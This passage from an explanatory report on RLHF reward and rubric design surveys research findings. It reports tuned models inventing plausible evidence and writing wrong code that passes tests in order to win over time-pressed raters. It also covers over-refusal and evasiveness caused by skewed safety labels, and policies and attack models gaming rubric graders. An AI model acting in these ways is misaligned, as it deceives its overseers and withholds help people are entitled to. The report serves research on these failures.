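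For one task, models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer. They could consult the passage, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people at least ten minutes to read. For the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

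The researchers compared models before and after tuning. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, which roughly matched how students judged programs in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Increase in human approval, points | Wrong answers that people accepted, before tuning | Wrong answers that people accepted, after tuning |
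|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had become more convincing, but their correctness barely changed. When answering questions, the tuned models invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote. The evaluators spent as much time as before or slightly more, so they hadn't become lazy.

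Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later cast doubt on the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that neither reward model for the question task received the passage, and that the policy received only the beginning of it. In roughly 86 to 88% of cases, that part lacked the information needed to answer the question. The policy couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward model couldn't check its answers, so training could reward little except more persuasive arguments.

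Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena reward model, this time giving both the policy and the reward model the full passage. They also switched to a newer version of Llama and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during tuning, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer Llama but withheld the passage again, accuracy remained close to chance. They retrained only this one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They found that about a third of the prompts in the programming task had also been cut short, but they did not test how much this mattered.

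Wen and colleagues reply, in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate real raters who don't have time to check long documents. That fairly describes much rating work, but a reward model that never sees the source is an extreme case. The original experiment is good evidence that people under time pressure accept convincing errors, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models produce more of them.

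Access to the facts made a large difference in the repeated experiment, even though the reward model was trained on Arena votes, which involve no correctness criterion. Hosking and colleagues explicitly asked their crowdworkers about factual errors and told them to look things up, but the crowdworkers still missed most of the errors. A correctness criterion helps only to the extent that raters can check the facts and actually do so.

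A simple calculation shows how much checking it takes. Suppose one answer is right but hedged, and the other is wrong but confident. Raters find the error with probability c, and then choose the right answer. Otherwise, they choose the confident one 70% of the time. The right answer wins with probability

c + 0.3(1 − c)

which passes 50% only if c is above about 0.29. If raters find errors as rarely as the crowdworkers did in authoritative answers, about one time in eleven, the right answer wins only 36% of the time. A reward model trained on such pairs would learn to prefer confident mistakes from labels that the developer had collected under the heading of correctness.

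Developers can increase c by giving raters more time, showing them the relevant part of the source, or assigning them questions in their own field. The instruction to use Google may also have helped Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, but the study had no comparison group without it, so the size of any effect is unknown.

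## When safety labels teach needless refusal

People who judge the overall quality of answers tend to rate refusals lower, as Chatbot Arena users and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did. Labels that favour refusals are more likely to come from the comparisons that developers collect for safety. Leaving something out of the instructions for those comparisons can be enough to make a model refuse harmless requests.

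### Evasive answers in Anthropic's labels

While developing its 2022 assistant, Anthropic found that many tuned models gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive message, recommending therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes this to tuning too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model probably only had to recognize and decline harmful requests to score well on red-teaming prompts, which is easier to learn than giving good advice. The policy's harmlessness scores rose to the top end of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within the normal range.

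The labels also taught the model little about how to respond skillfully to harmful requests. Anthropic's researchers wanted what they called a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it. But crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response at every turn, so the data mainly showed what to avoid. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during tuning, without changing the labels.

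A reward model trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness labels did much worse than chance on the other set. One trained mainly on harmlessness would usually prefer the less helpful of two answers to an ordinary question. Reward models trained on both sets did well on both, and the proportions of the two mattered less for larger models.

Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported in *Constitutional AI* that Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. They concluded that this happened because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful inputs, and added that asking them to choose the more harmful response may also have contributed. Many of these labels may have been reasonable, since the requests were harmful, but the model also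 became evasive about questions that were merely controversial.

### A new instruction about evasiveness

For *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic told crowdworkers comparing its models that if two responses were similarly harmless, they should prefer the more thoughtful and open one to the more evasive one. The earlier instruction had only asked for the more harmless response. Suppose a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and one response says "I can't answer that" while the other explains that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. A crowdworker could choose either response under the earlier instruction, but should choose the explanation under the new one.

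Anthropic ranks models by Elo scores, which it calculates from how often each model wins its comparisons. In the earlier paper, a model tuned for both helpfulness and harmlessness had a large lead in harmlessness over one tuned for helpfulness alone. In the new tests the lead was much smaller, and the harmlessness score of the model tuned for both fell in the later stages of tuning. Bai and colleagues suspect that this model was becoming more evasive, which the new instruction penalized.

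Another of their measurements supports this explanation. They trained a language model to predict the harmfulness rating, from 0 to 4, that people would give a conversation. By this measure, the same policy became less harmful as tuning went on, so the fall in its Elo score is more likely to reflect evasiveness than growing harmfulness.

This wasn't a controlled test of the instruction, because Anthropic had also switched from workers hired through Upwork and Mechanical Turk to workers from Surge AI, and had started tuning from different models. The instruction also applied only to the tests. The human labels used to train the reward models came from the earlier period, so the results don't show whether the new wording would have produced a less evasive reward model.

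To get a less evasive assistant, Bai and colleagues replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from a language model that followed written principles. They report that the resulting assistant was virtually never evasive. People preferred it in tests, but they had been given the instruction against evasiveness. With too much tuning, the assistant scolded users or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive responses and thought the answers improved, but they did not measure the effect.

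### The instruction OpenAI left out

OpenAI's work on rule-based rewards provides more direct evidence that a gap in raters' instructions can cause over-refusal. Mu and colleagues began with two documents. The content policy sorted requests about erotic material, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm into those that were unsafe and those that were acceptable. The behaviour policy assigned each category one of three types of response:

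- **Hard refusal:** a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, for requests such as instructions for a crime.
- **Soft refusal:** a more careful reply for users at risk of self-harm, which acknowledges their emotional state but gives no methods.
- **Compliance:** a full answer, including for requests close to the boundary, such as classifying a hateful text or writing a story in which the main character commits suicide.

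The raters knew both policies and had labelled similar prompts for several months. For each prompt, they generated four answers and scored them from 1 to 7. In simplified form, the guideline for requests the model should refuse was to give 7 to a short apology with a statement of inability, take off a point for each fault, such as judgmental language, and give 1 to an answer with disallowed content. OpenAI told raters to vary the quality of the four answers as much as possible, but did not initially specify how many of the safe prompts should have a refusal among their badly rated answers.

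The first model tuned on these labels had a perfect safety score but refused every safe prompt in OpenAI's test set. The safety comparisons made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data. Looking for the cause, the researchers found that only a third of the safe prompts had a refusal that was rated badly. Across the safety data, favoured refusals outnumbered disfavoured ones by three to one.

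A simple calculation shows how large a bias this could create. Suppose the reward model ignored the prompt and gave every refusal the same bonus. Refusals win 75% of their comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model would fit a bonus of

ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

With a weak drift penalty (β = 0.2), the best policy would multiply the odds of a refusal by e^(1.10/0.2), or about 243. If the starting model refused 1% of safe requests, and refusals and answers otherwise scored the same, the tuned model would refuse about 71% of them.

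OpenAI's reward model took some account of the prompt. On safe prompts, it gave refusals almost the same average score as helpful answers, while a reward model trained only on helpfulness data clearly separated the two. This near-tie in average scores doesn't explain why the policy refused every time. Stock refusals may have scored consistently while the quality of real answers varied, but the researchers did not test this.

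The raters correctly followed the guideline by rating good refusals highly on requests that called for them. But on two-thirds of the safe prompts, none of the answers they compared was a refusal, so the labels contained no evidence that refusing was wrong there. The omission in the instructions biased the reward model by affecting which answers were compared.

To correct the data, the researchers replaced one less-than-ideal answer to every safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50 they had prepared. The data then contained roughly equal numbers of favoured and disfavoured refusals, which would reduce the bonus in the calculation to zero. The retrained model no longer refused everything. This is stronger evidence of a cause than Anthropic's comparison of two different projects, because the researchers changed the refusals in the data and saw a large change in the policy.

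### Results with corrected labels and with rules

The corrected model still refused about 15% of safe prompts. The table compares it with a model tuned only on helpfulness data and one tuned with rule-based rewards. For the human evaluation, experienced members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. They classified 283 prompts as safe to answer and 70 as prompts to refuse. The automatic evaluation used a larger internal set of prompts.

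| Tuning data or reward | Safe prompts answered, human evaluation | Free of disallowed content, human evaluation | Safe prompts answered, automatic | Free of disallowed content, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 98.1% | 93.6% | 97.8% | 87.0% |
| With corrected human safety labels | 84.7% | 100.0% | 84.4% | 99.0% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.0% | 97.3% | 95.0% | 94.0% |

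The model trained with rules answered about 12 percentage points more of the safe prompts than the model trained on human labels, but scored about 3 points lower on safety. Whether that is an improvement depends on how dangerous the remaining failures are. On unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 4.0% of the rule-trained model's answers contained disallowed content, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human labels and about 31% for the model trained only on helpfulness data.

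Part of the difference may come from how the two methods classified the prompts. Raters decided which requests deserved an answer for the human-label model, while the rule-based method classified requests automatically. Human labels matched only 85% of the automatic "safe" classifications, so some of the apparent caution in the human data may be disagreement about the content policy.

Rater discretion affected the labels too. In one experiment by Mu and colleagues, some raters favoured replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users outside the US. The raters were trying to be careful, but nobody had told them to consider where the user lived.

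### How the rules become a reward

With rule-based rewards, the developer doesn't have to convert the safety guideline into preference labels before tuning. Instead, the developer breaks it into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "expresses an inability to comply", "criticizes the user's request" and "gives a complete and accurate response". During tuning, a grading language model reads the prompt and each answer and estimates the probability that each proposition is true.

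Rules then define which combinations of propositions are good for each type of response. For a safe request, the ideal answer complies and is helpful, and a refusal is unacceptable. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, the ideal answer refuses without judging the user, and complying is unacceptable. The same proposition can therefore count in favor of an answer to one prompt and against an answer to another.

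The total reward adds these judgments to the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each feature φ is the estimated probability that a proposition is true or that an answer belongs to a class such as "ideal", and each w is a fitted weight. There are 18 features for safe requests, 20 for hard refusals and 23 for soft refusals.

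To fit the weights, OpenAI had a model write four answers to each prompt: one ideal, two with various faults and one unacceptable. The rules determine which answer in each pair is better, and training minimizes

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

The loss is zero once the better answer is at least one point ahead. If the helpfulness model gives 3 points to instructions for a crime and 1 point to a refusal, the weighted rules have to favour the refusal by at least 3 points for the loss to be zero. Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough.

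This method doesn't need badly rated refusals in the preference data, because the grader detects when the policy refuses a safe request during tuning and lowers the reward. When the researchers added the rules to the reward model trained on corrected human labels, a smaller policy tuned against it refused 16% fewer safe requests.

The rules depend on an accurate grader. The largest grading model judged propositions correctly 93.6% of the time on examples the researchers had labelled by hand, and the smallest only 43.8%. Over-refusal decreased as the grader got larger. The method must also match each prompt to the right rules. If it classifies a safe question as one to refuse, it will reward the model for refusing. The automatic evaluation used the same propositions as the training reward, so the human evaluation is the better evidence that the method worked.

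### Refusals as rejected answers

Developers who still want preference pairs can include the missing examples of needless refusal from the start. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA did this for the reward model behind its open language model of the same name. For each harmful prompt, the chosen answer is safe and the rejected one is unsafe. For each safe prompt, the chosen answer is an ordinary safe response and the rejected one is a needless refusal. NVIDIA produced these refusals with a template that prompts a model to refuse. It generated candidates with five open models and randomly selected one pair per prompt.

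Every safe prompt therefore supplies evidence against refusing, whereas only a third of OpenAI's safe prompts originally did. The reward model can't fit the data for both safe and harmful prompts by favouring refusals everywhere. The balance between refusing and answering still depends on how many prompts of each kind the developer includes, and on how often the chosen answers to harmful prompts are refusals.

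Template refusals may also be easier to recognize than natural ones. A reward model could learn to reject their stock phrases while still accepting evasive answers that don't contain the words "I can't". NVIDIA's main results for the finished model cover reasoning, coding, chat and several other skills, but don't include a test of over-refusal, so they don't show how well the pairs worked.

### Why correct labels can still spread refusal

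Balancing the refusals reduced OpenAI's problem but didn't eliminate it, and Meta's Llama 2 refused more harmless requests as the amount of safety data grew. Research from 2026 suggests this happens partly because harmful and harmless requests share much of their wording, so training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it more likely to refuse harmless ones.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested this by removing the harmful part of training requests. For example, they changed a request about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office into one about how to get documents from an office filing cabinet legally and securely. They then reworded the harmless versions at three levels, each less similar to the original. The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed refused these requests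 before and after new safety training.

| Harmless request | Before training | Trained only on refusals | Trained on refusals and ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original with the harm removed | 3.6% | 100.0% | 71.4% |
| Slightly reworded | 3.2% | 100.0% | 70.6% |
| Partly generalized | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Greatly generalized | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

When all the training examples were refusals, the model refused almost everything. In the last column, ordinary answers had four times the weight of refusals in training, but the model still refused most of the harmless versions. It refused them less often as their wording moved away from the harmful originals. The model had associated refusal with phrases such as "can you help me" and with harmless subjects such as filing cabinets.

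As a remedy, the researchers trained the model to answer 248 harmless versions of the harmful requests, in place of about 22,000 ordinary examples. Refusals of grade-school mathematics problems fell from 95.8% to 1.0%. On a difficult set of alarming but harmless requests, they fell from 99.9% to 59.2%, still far above the 16.8% before safety training. The model also became somewhat easier to misuse, since harmful requests in one test succeeded 8.0% of the time, up from 1.4%.

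Even a small proportion of refusals in the training data can teach a model to refuse needlessly. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, added 1,000 refusals of harmful requests to 20,000 ordinary examples. The three models they trained became much safer, but refused more than 20% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. One model's probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% during training. Lu and colleagues found that harmful requests and harmless ones with alarming wording affected the model's parameters in similar ways, and that this similarity changed little during training.

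Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, describe the effect mathematically. For a harmless request, let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of the correct answer. After one small training step on harmful requests, m changes by approximately

η × (g_refuse − g_answer) · g_harmful

Here η is the size of the step and each g is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss on an example changes with each model parameter. The first two gradients are for refusing and answering the harmless request, and the third is the average for refusing harmful ones. The dot measures how much two gradients point in the same direction. If the third gradient points more in the direction of the first than the second, the model becomes more likely to refuse the harmless request, even though every label is correct.

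Chen and colleagues found this imbalance in Llama 2. Gradients from harmful requests also closely resembled one another, so their effects could add up over many steps, while gradients from ordinary requests varied more. The researchers propose removing the shared component from training updates on harmless requests that sound dangerous, and training the model to represent the two kinds of request differently.

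The evidence in these three papers comes mainly from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. A reward model built from a similar language model could also confuse harmless questions with harmful ones that resemble them, and so score refusals of the harmless questions too high. That would help explain why OpenAI's corrected labels still led to over-refusal, but confirming it would require repeating the experiments with a reward model.

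According to Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, training a model to reason about a request before answering helps only partly, because the reasoning often just justifies a decision the model has already made.

### Rewarding safe help instead of refusal

OpenAI changed its approach to safety training in 2025. Until then, it had taught models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how fragile this was in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks compound in two wordings. It answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

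OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between answering directly, giving general information without dangerous detail, and declining while suggesting an alternative. OpenAI also changed the test in its content policy on crime from whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing to whether the response would make harm materially easier. The model can therefore answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of common methods, but it still refuses a user who states a clear intention to cause harm.

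During reinforcement learning, each response receives a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (h) and another for compliance with the content policy (s). The reward is their product:

r = h × s

Multiplying safety (s) by helpfulness (h) means that neither can make up for a complete lack of the other. A seriously unsafe answer has s = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A bare refusal may have s = 1, but with h = 0.1 its reward is only 0.1. A weighted sum would give the refusal full credit for safety, so a large enough safety weight could make it score highest.

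A response is directly helpful if it does what the user asked, and indirectly helpful if it explains a refusal clearly or offers a suitable alternative. Rewarding indirect helpfulness encourages better refusals when they are necessary, but it could also reward unnecessary ones. Suppose a full answer to a permitted question scores 0.9 for helpfulness, and the safety grader mistakenly gives it 0.6. Its reward is the product, 0.54. A polite redirection that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.60, so the model learns to redirect a user it should have answered.

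Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches by training otherwise similar versions of a model like o4-mini. They tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and rated the helpfulness of safe responses from 1 to 4, with a bare refusal scoring 1. Helpfulness rose by more than a point on prompts with malicious intent, but the gains on harmless and ambiguous prompts were small, though statistically significant. So the largest improvement came from making necessary refusals more useful, and the evidence that the method reduces over-refusal is weaker.

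Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's content policy, also compared responses to 2,000 prompts. They found the new version's response more helpful 53% of the time and the old version's 30%; the rest were ties. They rated 90% of the new responses safe, compared with 87% of the old. The two versions learned from different example answers as well as different rewards, so the comparison doesn't show how much multiplying the scores contributed.

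Other developers and researchers have moved in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse, and tries to make the refusals more constructive. With such a method, a model could give better refusals but still refuse as many harmless requests as before.

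### Measuring needless refusal

The usual test gives a model harmless requests that sound dangerous and counts how many it refuses. XSTest has 250 such prompts, which researchers wrote by hand and experts checked. One asks how to kill a Python process, much like the Linux question at the beginning. CoCoNot has 379 prompts, which researchers developed from handwritten examples with the help of GPT-4. OR-Bench is larger, and Xue and colleagues' remedy still left a refusal rate of 59.2% on its hard subset.

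The measured rate of needless refusal depends heavily on the prompts. OpenAI's model with corrected human labels refused 4.5% of the XSTest prompts but 15.6% of the safe prompts in OpenAI's internal test. Many of the internal prompts were close to the boundaries of OpenAI's content policy, where refusals are more likely.

What counts as over-refusal depends on the developer's content policy, so Mu and colleagues left out 52 XSTest prompts that fell outside the scope of OpenAI's policy. Another developer might forbid some requests that OpenAI allows, so if one company's model refuses more of the same prompts than another's, the reason may be a stricter policy rather than a less accurate model.

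Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. Xue and colleagues searched for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This is easy, but it misses replies that change the subject and can wrongly count an answer that refuses one detail and supplies everything else. Mu and colleagues used a language model to judge the XSTest answers and had people judge some of them. The four-point helpfulness scale in the safe-completions study can record partial answers, which matters more as models stop giving bare refusals.

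A low refusal rate means little without a test on harmful requests, because a model that answers everything will never over-refuse. Mu and colleagues combined the two results into an F1 score, which for a safety rate a and an answer rate b is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

The first OpenAI model scored 100% on safety but answered no safe prompts, so its F1 score was zero, although a plain average of the two rates would have been 50%. In the human evaluation, the rule-trained model scored 97.1, the model tuned only for helpfulness 95.8, and the model trained on corrected human safety labels 91.7. F1 gives needless refusals and unsafe answers equal weight, which few developers would accept when the unsafe answer helps with a serious crime.

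Training on test prompts can make a remedy look better than it is. Lu and colleagues trained their models on the same 250 XSTest prompts they later used for evaluation, teaching them to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Their four other tests of over-refusal are better evidence of whether the method works on new requests.

These tests measure the tuned model, but a developer can check the reward model before tuning starts. The developer has it score a good answer and a refusal for each safe prompt, then counts how often the refusal scores higher. Mu and colleagues ran a similar check on their rule-based rewards, counting how often a faulty answer outranked the ideal one. With the human labels, they found the problem only after tuning had produced a model that refused everything. The reward model scored refusals of safe requests almost as high as good answers.

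## When a model applies the rubric

Most direct tests of a rubric's wording use language models as raters, because a model can rate the same answers under two sets of instructions with no memory of the first round. Human raters remember their earlier ratings, get tired and differ from one another, which makes the effect of the wording harder to isolate.

Developers use model raters in two ways. In the first, the model compares or scores a fixed set of answers, and developers use the labels to train a reward model or, with DPO, the policy itself. Anthropic got its harmlessness labels this way for *Constitutional AI*. In the second, a grading model scores the policy's new answers during training, as with OpenAI's rule-based rewards. The rubric's wording matters more in the second use, because the policy keeps adapting to whatever the grader accepts.

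### A checklist as a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong model write a separate checklist for each medical or scientific question, using a reference answer as a guide. Each checklist has 7 to 20 items, tagged Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then decides whether an answer meets each item, and the reward is a weighted average:

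reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here c is 1 if the answer meets the item and 0 if it doesn't. The weights w are 1.0 for Essential items, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. A Pitfall item describes a mistake, and the answer earns the points by avoiding it.

Suppose a user has twisted an ankle and asks whether to get an X-ray. The table shows how three invented answers score on an invented four-item checklist.

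| Item | Weight | Short answer | Long answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: says to get an X-ray if the user can't take four steps | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Important: gives tenderness over the ankle bone as another reason | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Optional: explains how to rest, cool and raise the ankle | 0.3 | No | Yes | No |
| Pitfall: avoids saying that an ankle the user can move can't be broken | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
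| Reward | | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

The long answer scores higher because it includes the home care. It would still get full marks if it ran to six paragraphs and wrongly recommended antibiotics for the sprain, because no rubric item covers length or antibiotics. If it had instead made the mistake the rubric lists, its reward would have fallen to 0.69.

The refusal scores far below both answers, although the checklist never mentions refusing. It still scores 0.31 because it contains nothing false. An answer that explained the home care but made the listed mistake would score only 0.10, so a policy that often made that mistake could score higher by refusing.

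Some checklists describe the mistake itself and give it a negative weight. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula in which an answer without the mistake earns points equal to the size of that weight. The three rewards in the example would be the same.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without a fixed scoring formula, in which the grader reads the whole checklist and gives one rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. It lets the grader mark down a bloated answer even if no item covers bloat, but it also restores the grader's discretion, so any preference for long or polished text can affect the rating.

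Commercial developers seem to train with such criteria too. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose technical reports suggest this, and notes that developers often document the practice only partly. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-playing data include expressiveness and creativity, so more vivid writing under those criteria is what its developers asked for.

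### Six prompts for the same answers

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closest to a controlled test of wording. They had Llama 3.1 70B score answers from 0 to 9 under six different prompts, built preference pairs from the scores, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set with DPO. The questions and the number of training pairs stayed the same. The table gives each trained model's average on five benchmarks.

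| Prompt for the rater | Average score |
|---|---|
| One answer at a time, no guidelines | 43.45 |
| Two answers, no guidelines | 41.47 |
| Two answers, with an explanation before scoring | 41.75 |
| Two answers, with general guidelines | 41.30 |
| Two answers, with general guidelines and an explanation | 41.23 |
| Two answers, with task-specific questions and an explanation | 40.33 |
| Before training | 34.03 |

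The shortest prompt produced the best model and the most detailed one produced the worst. The experimenters conclude that simple prompts make better use of a model's own judgment. Their results were consistent when they used a different set of questions and a different rater.

The largest gap in the table, about two points, is between scoring one answer and scoring two, which differ in format but not in criteria. Adding general guidelines changed the average by only 0.17 points, small enough to be chance. Those guidelines also had little content. For instance, they described an 8 or 9 as an "exceptional response that excels in all aspects" without naming any aspect, so we can infer almost nothing from the result about a rubric that ranks accuracy above style.

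The task-specific questions did name criteria, but Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than the rater, wrote them. Most restated the request, for example by asking whether the summary was clear and covered all the essential points. The rater had to base its score on how many questions it had answered "yes", so the score depended on the weaker model's criteria. The model trained this way scored 0.9 points lower than with general guidelines.

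With the simplest prompt, He et al. found no clear relationship between an answer's score and its length. Answers from Gemma 2 27B averaged 1,002 tokens and scored 6.14, while answers from the smaller Gemma 2 9B averaged 375 tokens and scored 7.11. These averages cover many questions, so they could hide a preference for the longer of two answers to the same question.

### Good and bad checklists

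In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) gave model raters checklists of varying quality and found that the quality of the criteria makes a large difference. They used the hard part of the RM-Bench test, where the worse answer in each pair is the more stylish one. For each pair, the model wrote five checklists, and GPT-5 graded them from 1 to 5. They kept 300 pairs that had at least one good checklist and one poor one.

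| Checklist given to the rater | Accuracy, Tulu 3 8B | Accuracy, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Good checklists raised accuracy by 8.2 and 13.6 points, and poor ones lowered it to well below what it was without a checklist. Style favours the wrong answer in these pairs, so the good checklists probably helped the raters disregard style.

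The size of the gain is less certain. GPT-5 graded the checklists partly on how well they separated the chosen answer from the rejected one, so a checklist rated "good" was partly one that pointed to the right answer. A developer writing criteria for new questions doesn't know which answer is right. Kawabata and Sugawara's remedy is to train one model to write helpful checklists and another to decide whether to trust each checklist. This raised accuracy on all of RM-Bench from 81.3% to 87.8% with Qwen3 8B, but only from 64.9% to 65.6% with Tulu 3 8B.

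People still write much better criteria than models do. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 difficult pairs of answers. In many pairs, the rejected answer was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. Experts wrote a checklist for each question without seeing the answers. The table shows how often several raters picked the better answer.

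| Rater | No checklist | Its own checklist | Human checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The model raters could apply good criteria but often failed to generate them. Writing more checklists didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it used 32 of its own checklists instead of 4. The researchers chose pairs that mislead ordinary raters, so the gain on everyday pairs would probably be smaller.

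In one of their examples, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. One answer asks for the rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates a total. The human checklist rewards asking for the rate, but the model's checklist covers only the calculation, so the rater chooses the answer that assumes 3%. In another example, a user asks for code that converts every possible SQL query for a different database, which isn't realistic. The model's checklist rewards the answer that claims to do it and penalizes the one that admits the limits and offers a partial converter.

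Raters made mistakes even when applying checklists written by people. One noted that an answer lacked the complete replacement code that the checklist required, but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. The rater treated a requirement as one consideration among several, which can let a well-written answer win despite criteria meant to prevent that.

The same pattern appears in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians, and tested them on 1,000 others. A model trained on a plain 1-to-10 rating scored 23.9%. Training with checklists that a model wrote without a reference answer raised the score to 32.0%, and checklists written with one raised it to 35.9%, about the same as the physicians' checklists (34.8%). However, training on a plain rating that compared each answer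 with the reference gave 31.7%. Much of the benefit came from telling the grader what a correct answer contains, and splitting that information into items added less.

Detailed criteria helped here and hurt in *AIR*, perhaps because the medical checklists contained facts that the grader might not have known, whereas the *AIR* questions mostly repeated the user's request. Checklists written for each medical question also did better than a fixed list of general items, such as "response is concise", applied to every question.

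### Reusable rubrics as measuring instruments

Many developers need one rubric for thousands of prompts. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, treat a reusable rubric as part of a measuring instrument, so the same model with two rubrics is in effect two raters. In their example, a shop's chatbot invents a 60-day return window when the real limit is 30 days. A rater whose rubric asks only for answers that are "helpful, factual, and clear" may give this answer a high score because it reads well.

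The researchers examined rubrics from several automatic methods, most of which extract criteria from preference data. They measured whether the criteria are well formed, whether different raters agree when using them, whether the resulting verdicts match human choices, and how easily a bad answer can score well. For the last measure, one model writes answers designed to score at least 7 out of 10 on a criterion while violating its purpose. A second model scores them, and a third, which doesn't see the scores, decides whether each high-scoring answer does violate that purpose.

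Rubrics from five existing methods matched human choices almost equally often, between 67.5% and 68.7% of the time. But attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against the most resistant rubric and 51.7% against the least resistant. A developer who chose a rubric only by its agreement with human labels could easily pick one that a policy would learn to exploit. But the most resistant rubric's criteria apply to only 3% of prompts on average.

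Agreement between raters doesn't protect a rubric from attacks either. Three models applying one short rubric extracted from HH-RLHF had an agreement of 0.81, where 1 is perfect, yet 68.7% of attacks on the rubric succeeded. The models may have agreed because they were all making the same mistake.

Roy and colleagues repaired their own rubric by rewriting criteria, for example by adding a clause on what not to reward or a cap on the score when something essential is missing. Successful attacks fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, with almost no loss of agreement. These rates depend on the models involved, and people who checked the cheats flagged by the third model confirmed only 72.7% of them.

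The researchers' method initially chose criteria partly by how often the two answers in a pair differed on them. Length often differs, so it can enter a rubric this way even if longer answers win only about half the time. As a separate fix, they kept only criteria that favoured the answer people had chosen, which raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. With one smaller rater, though, the improved rubric did worse than no rubric.

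### Higher scores for worse answers

In the studies above, the answers were mostly fixed before anyone applied the criteria, but during reinforcement learning the policy can change its answers to suit the checklist. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with checklist rewards from either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models not used in the training then judged the same answers against the same checklists.

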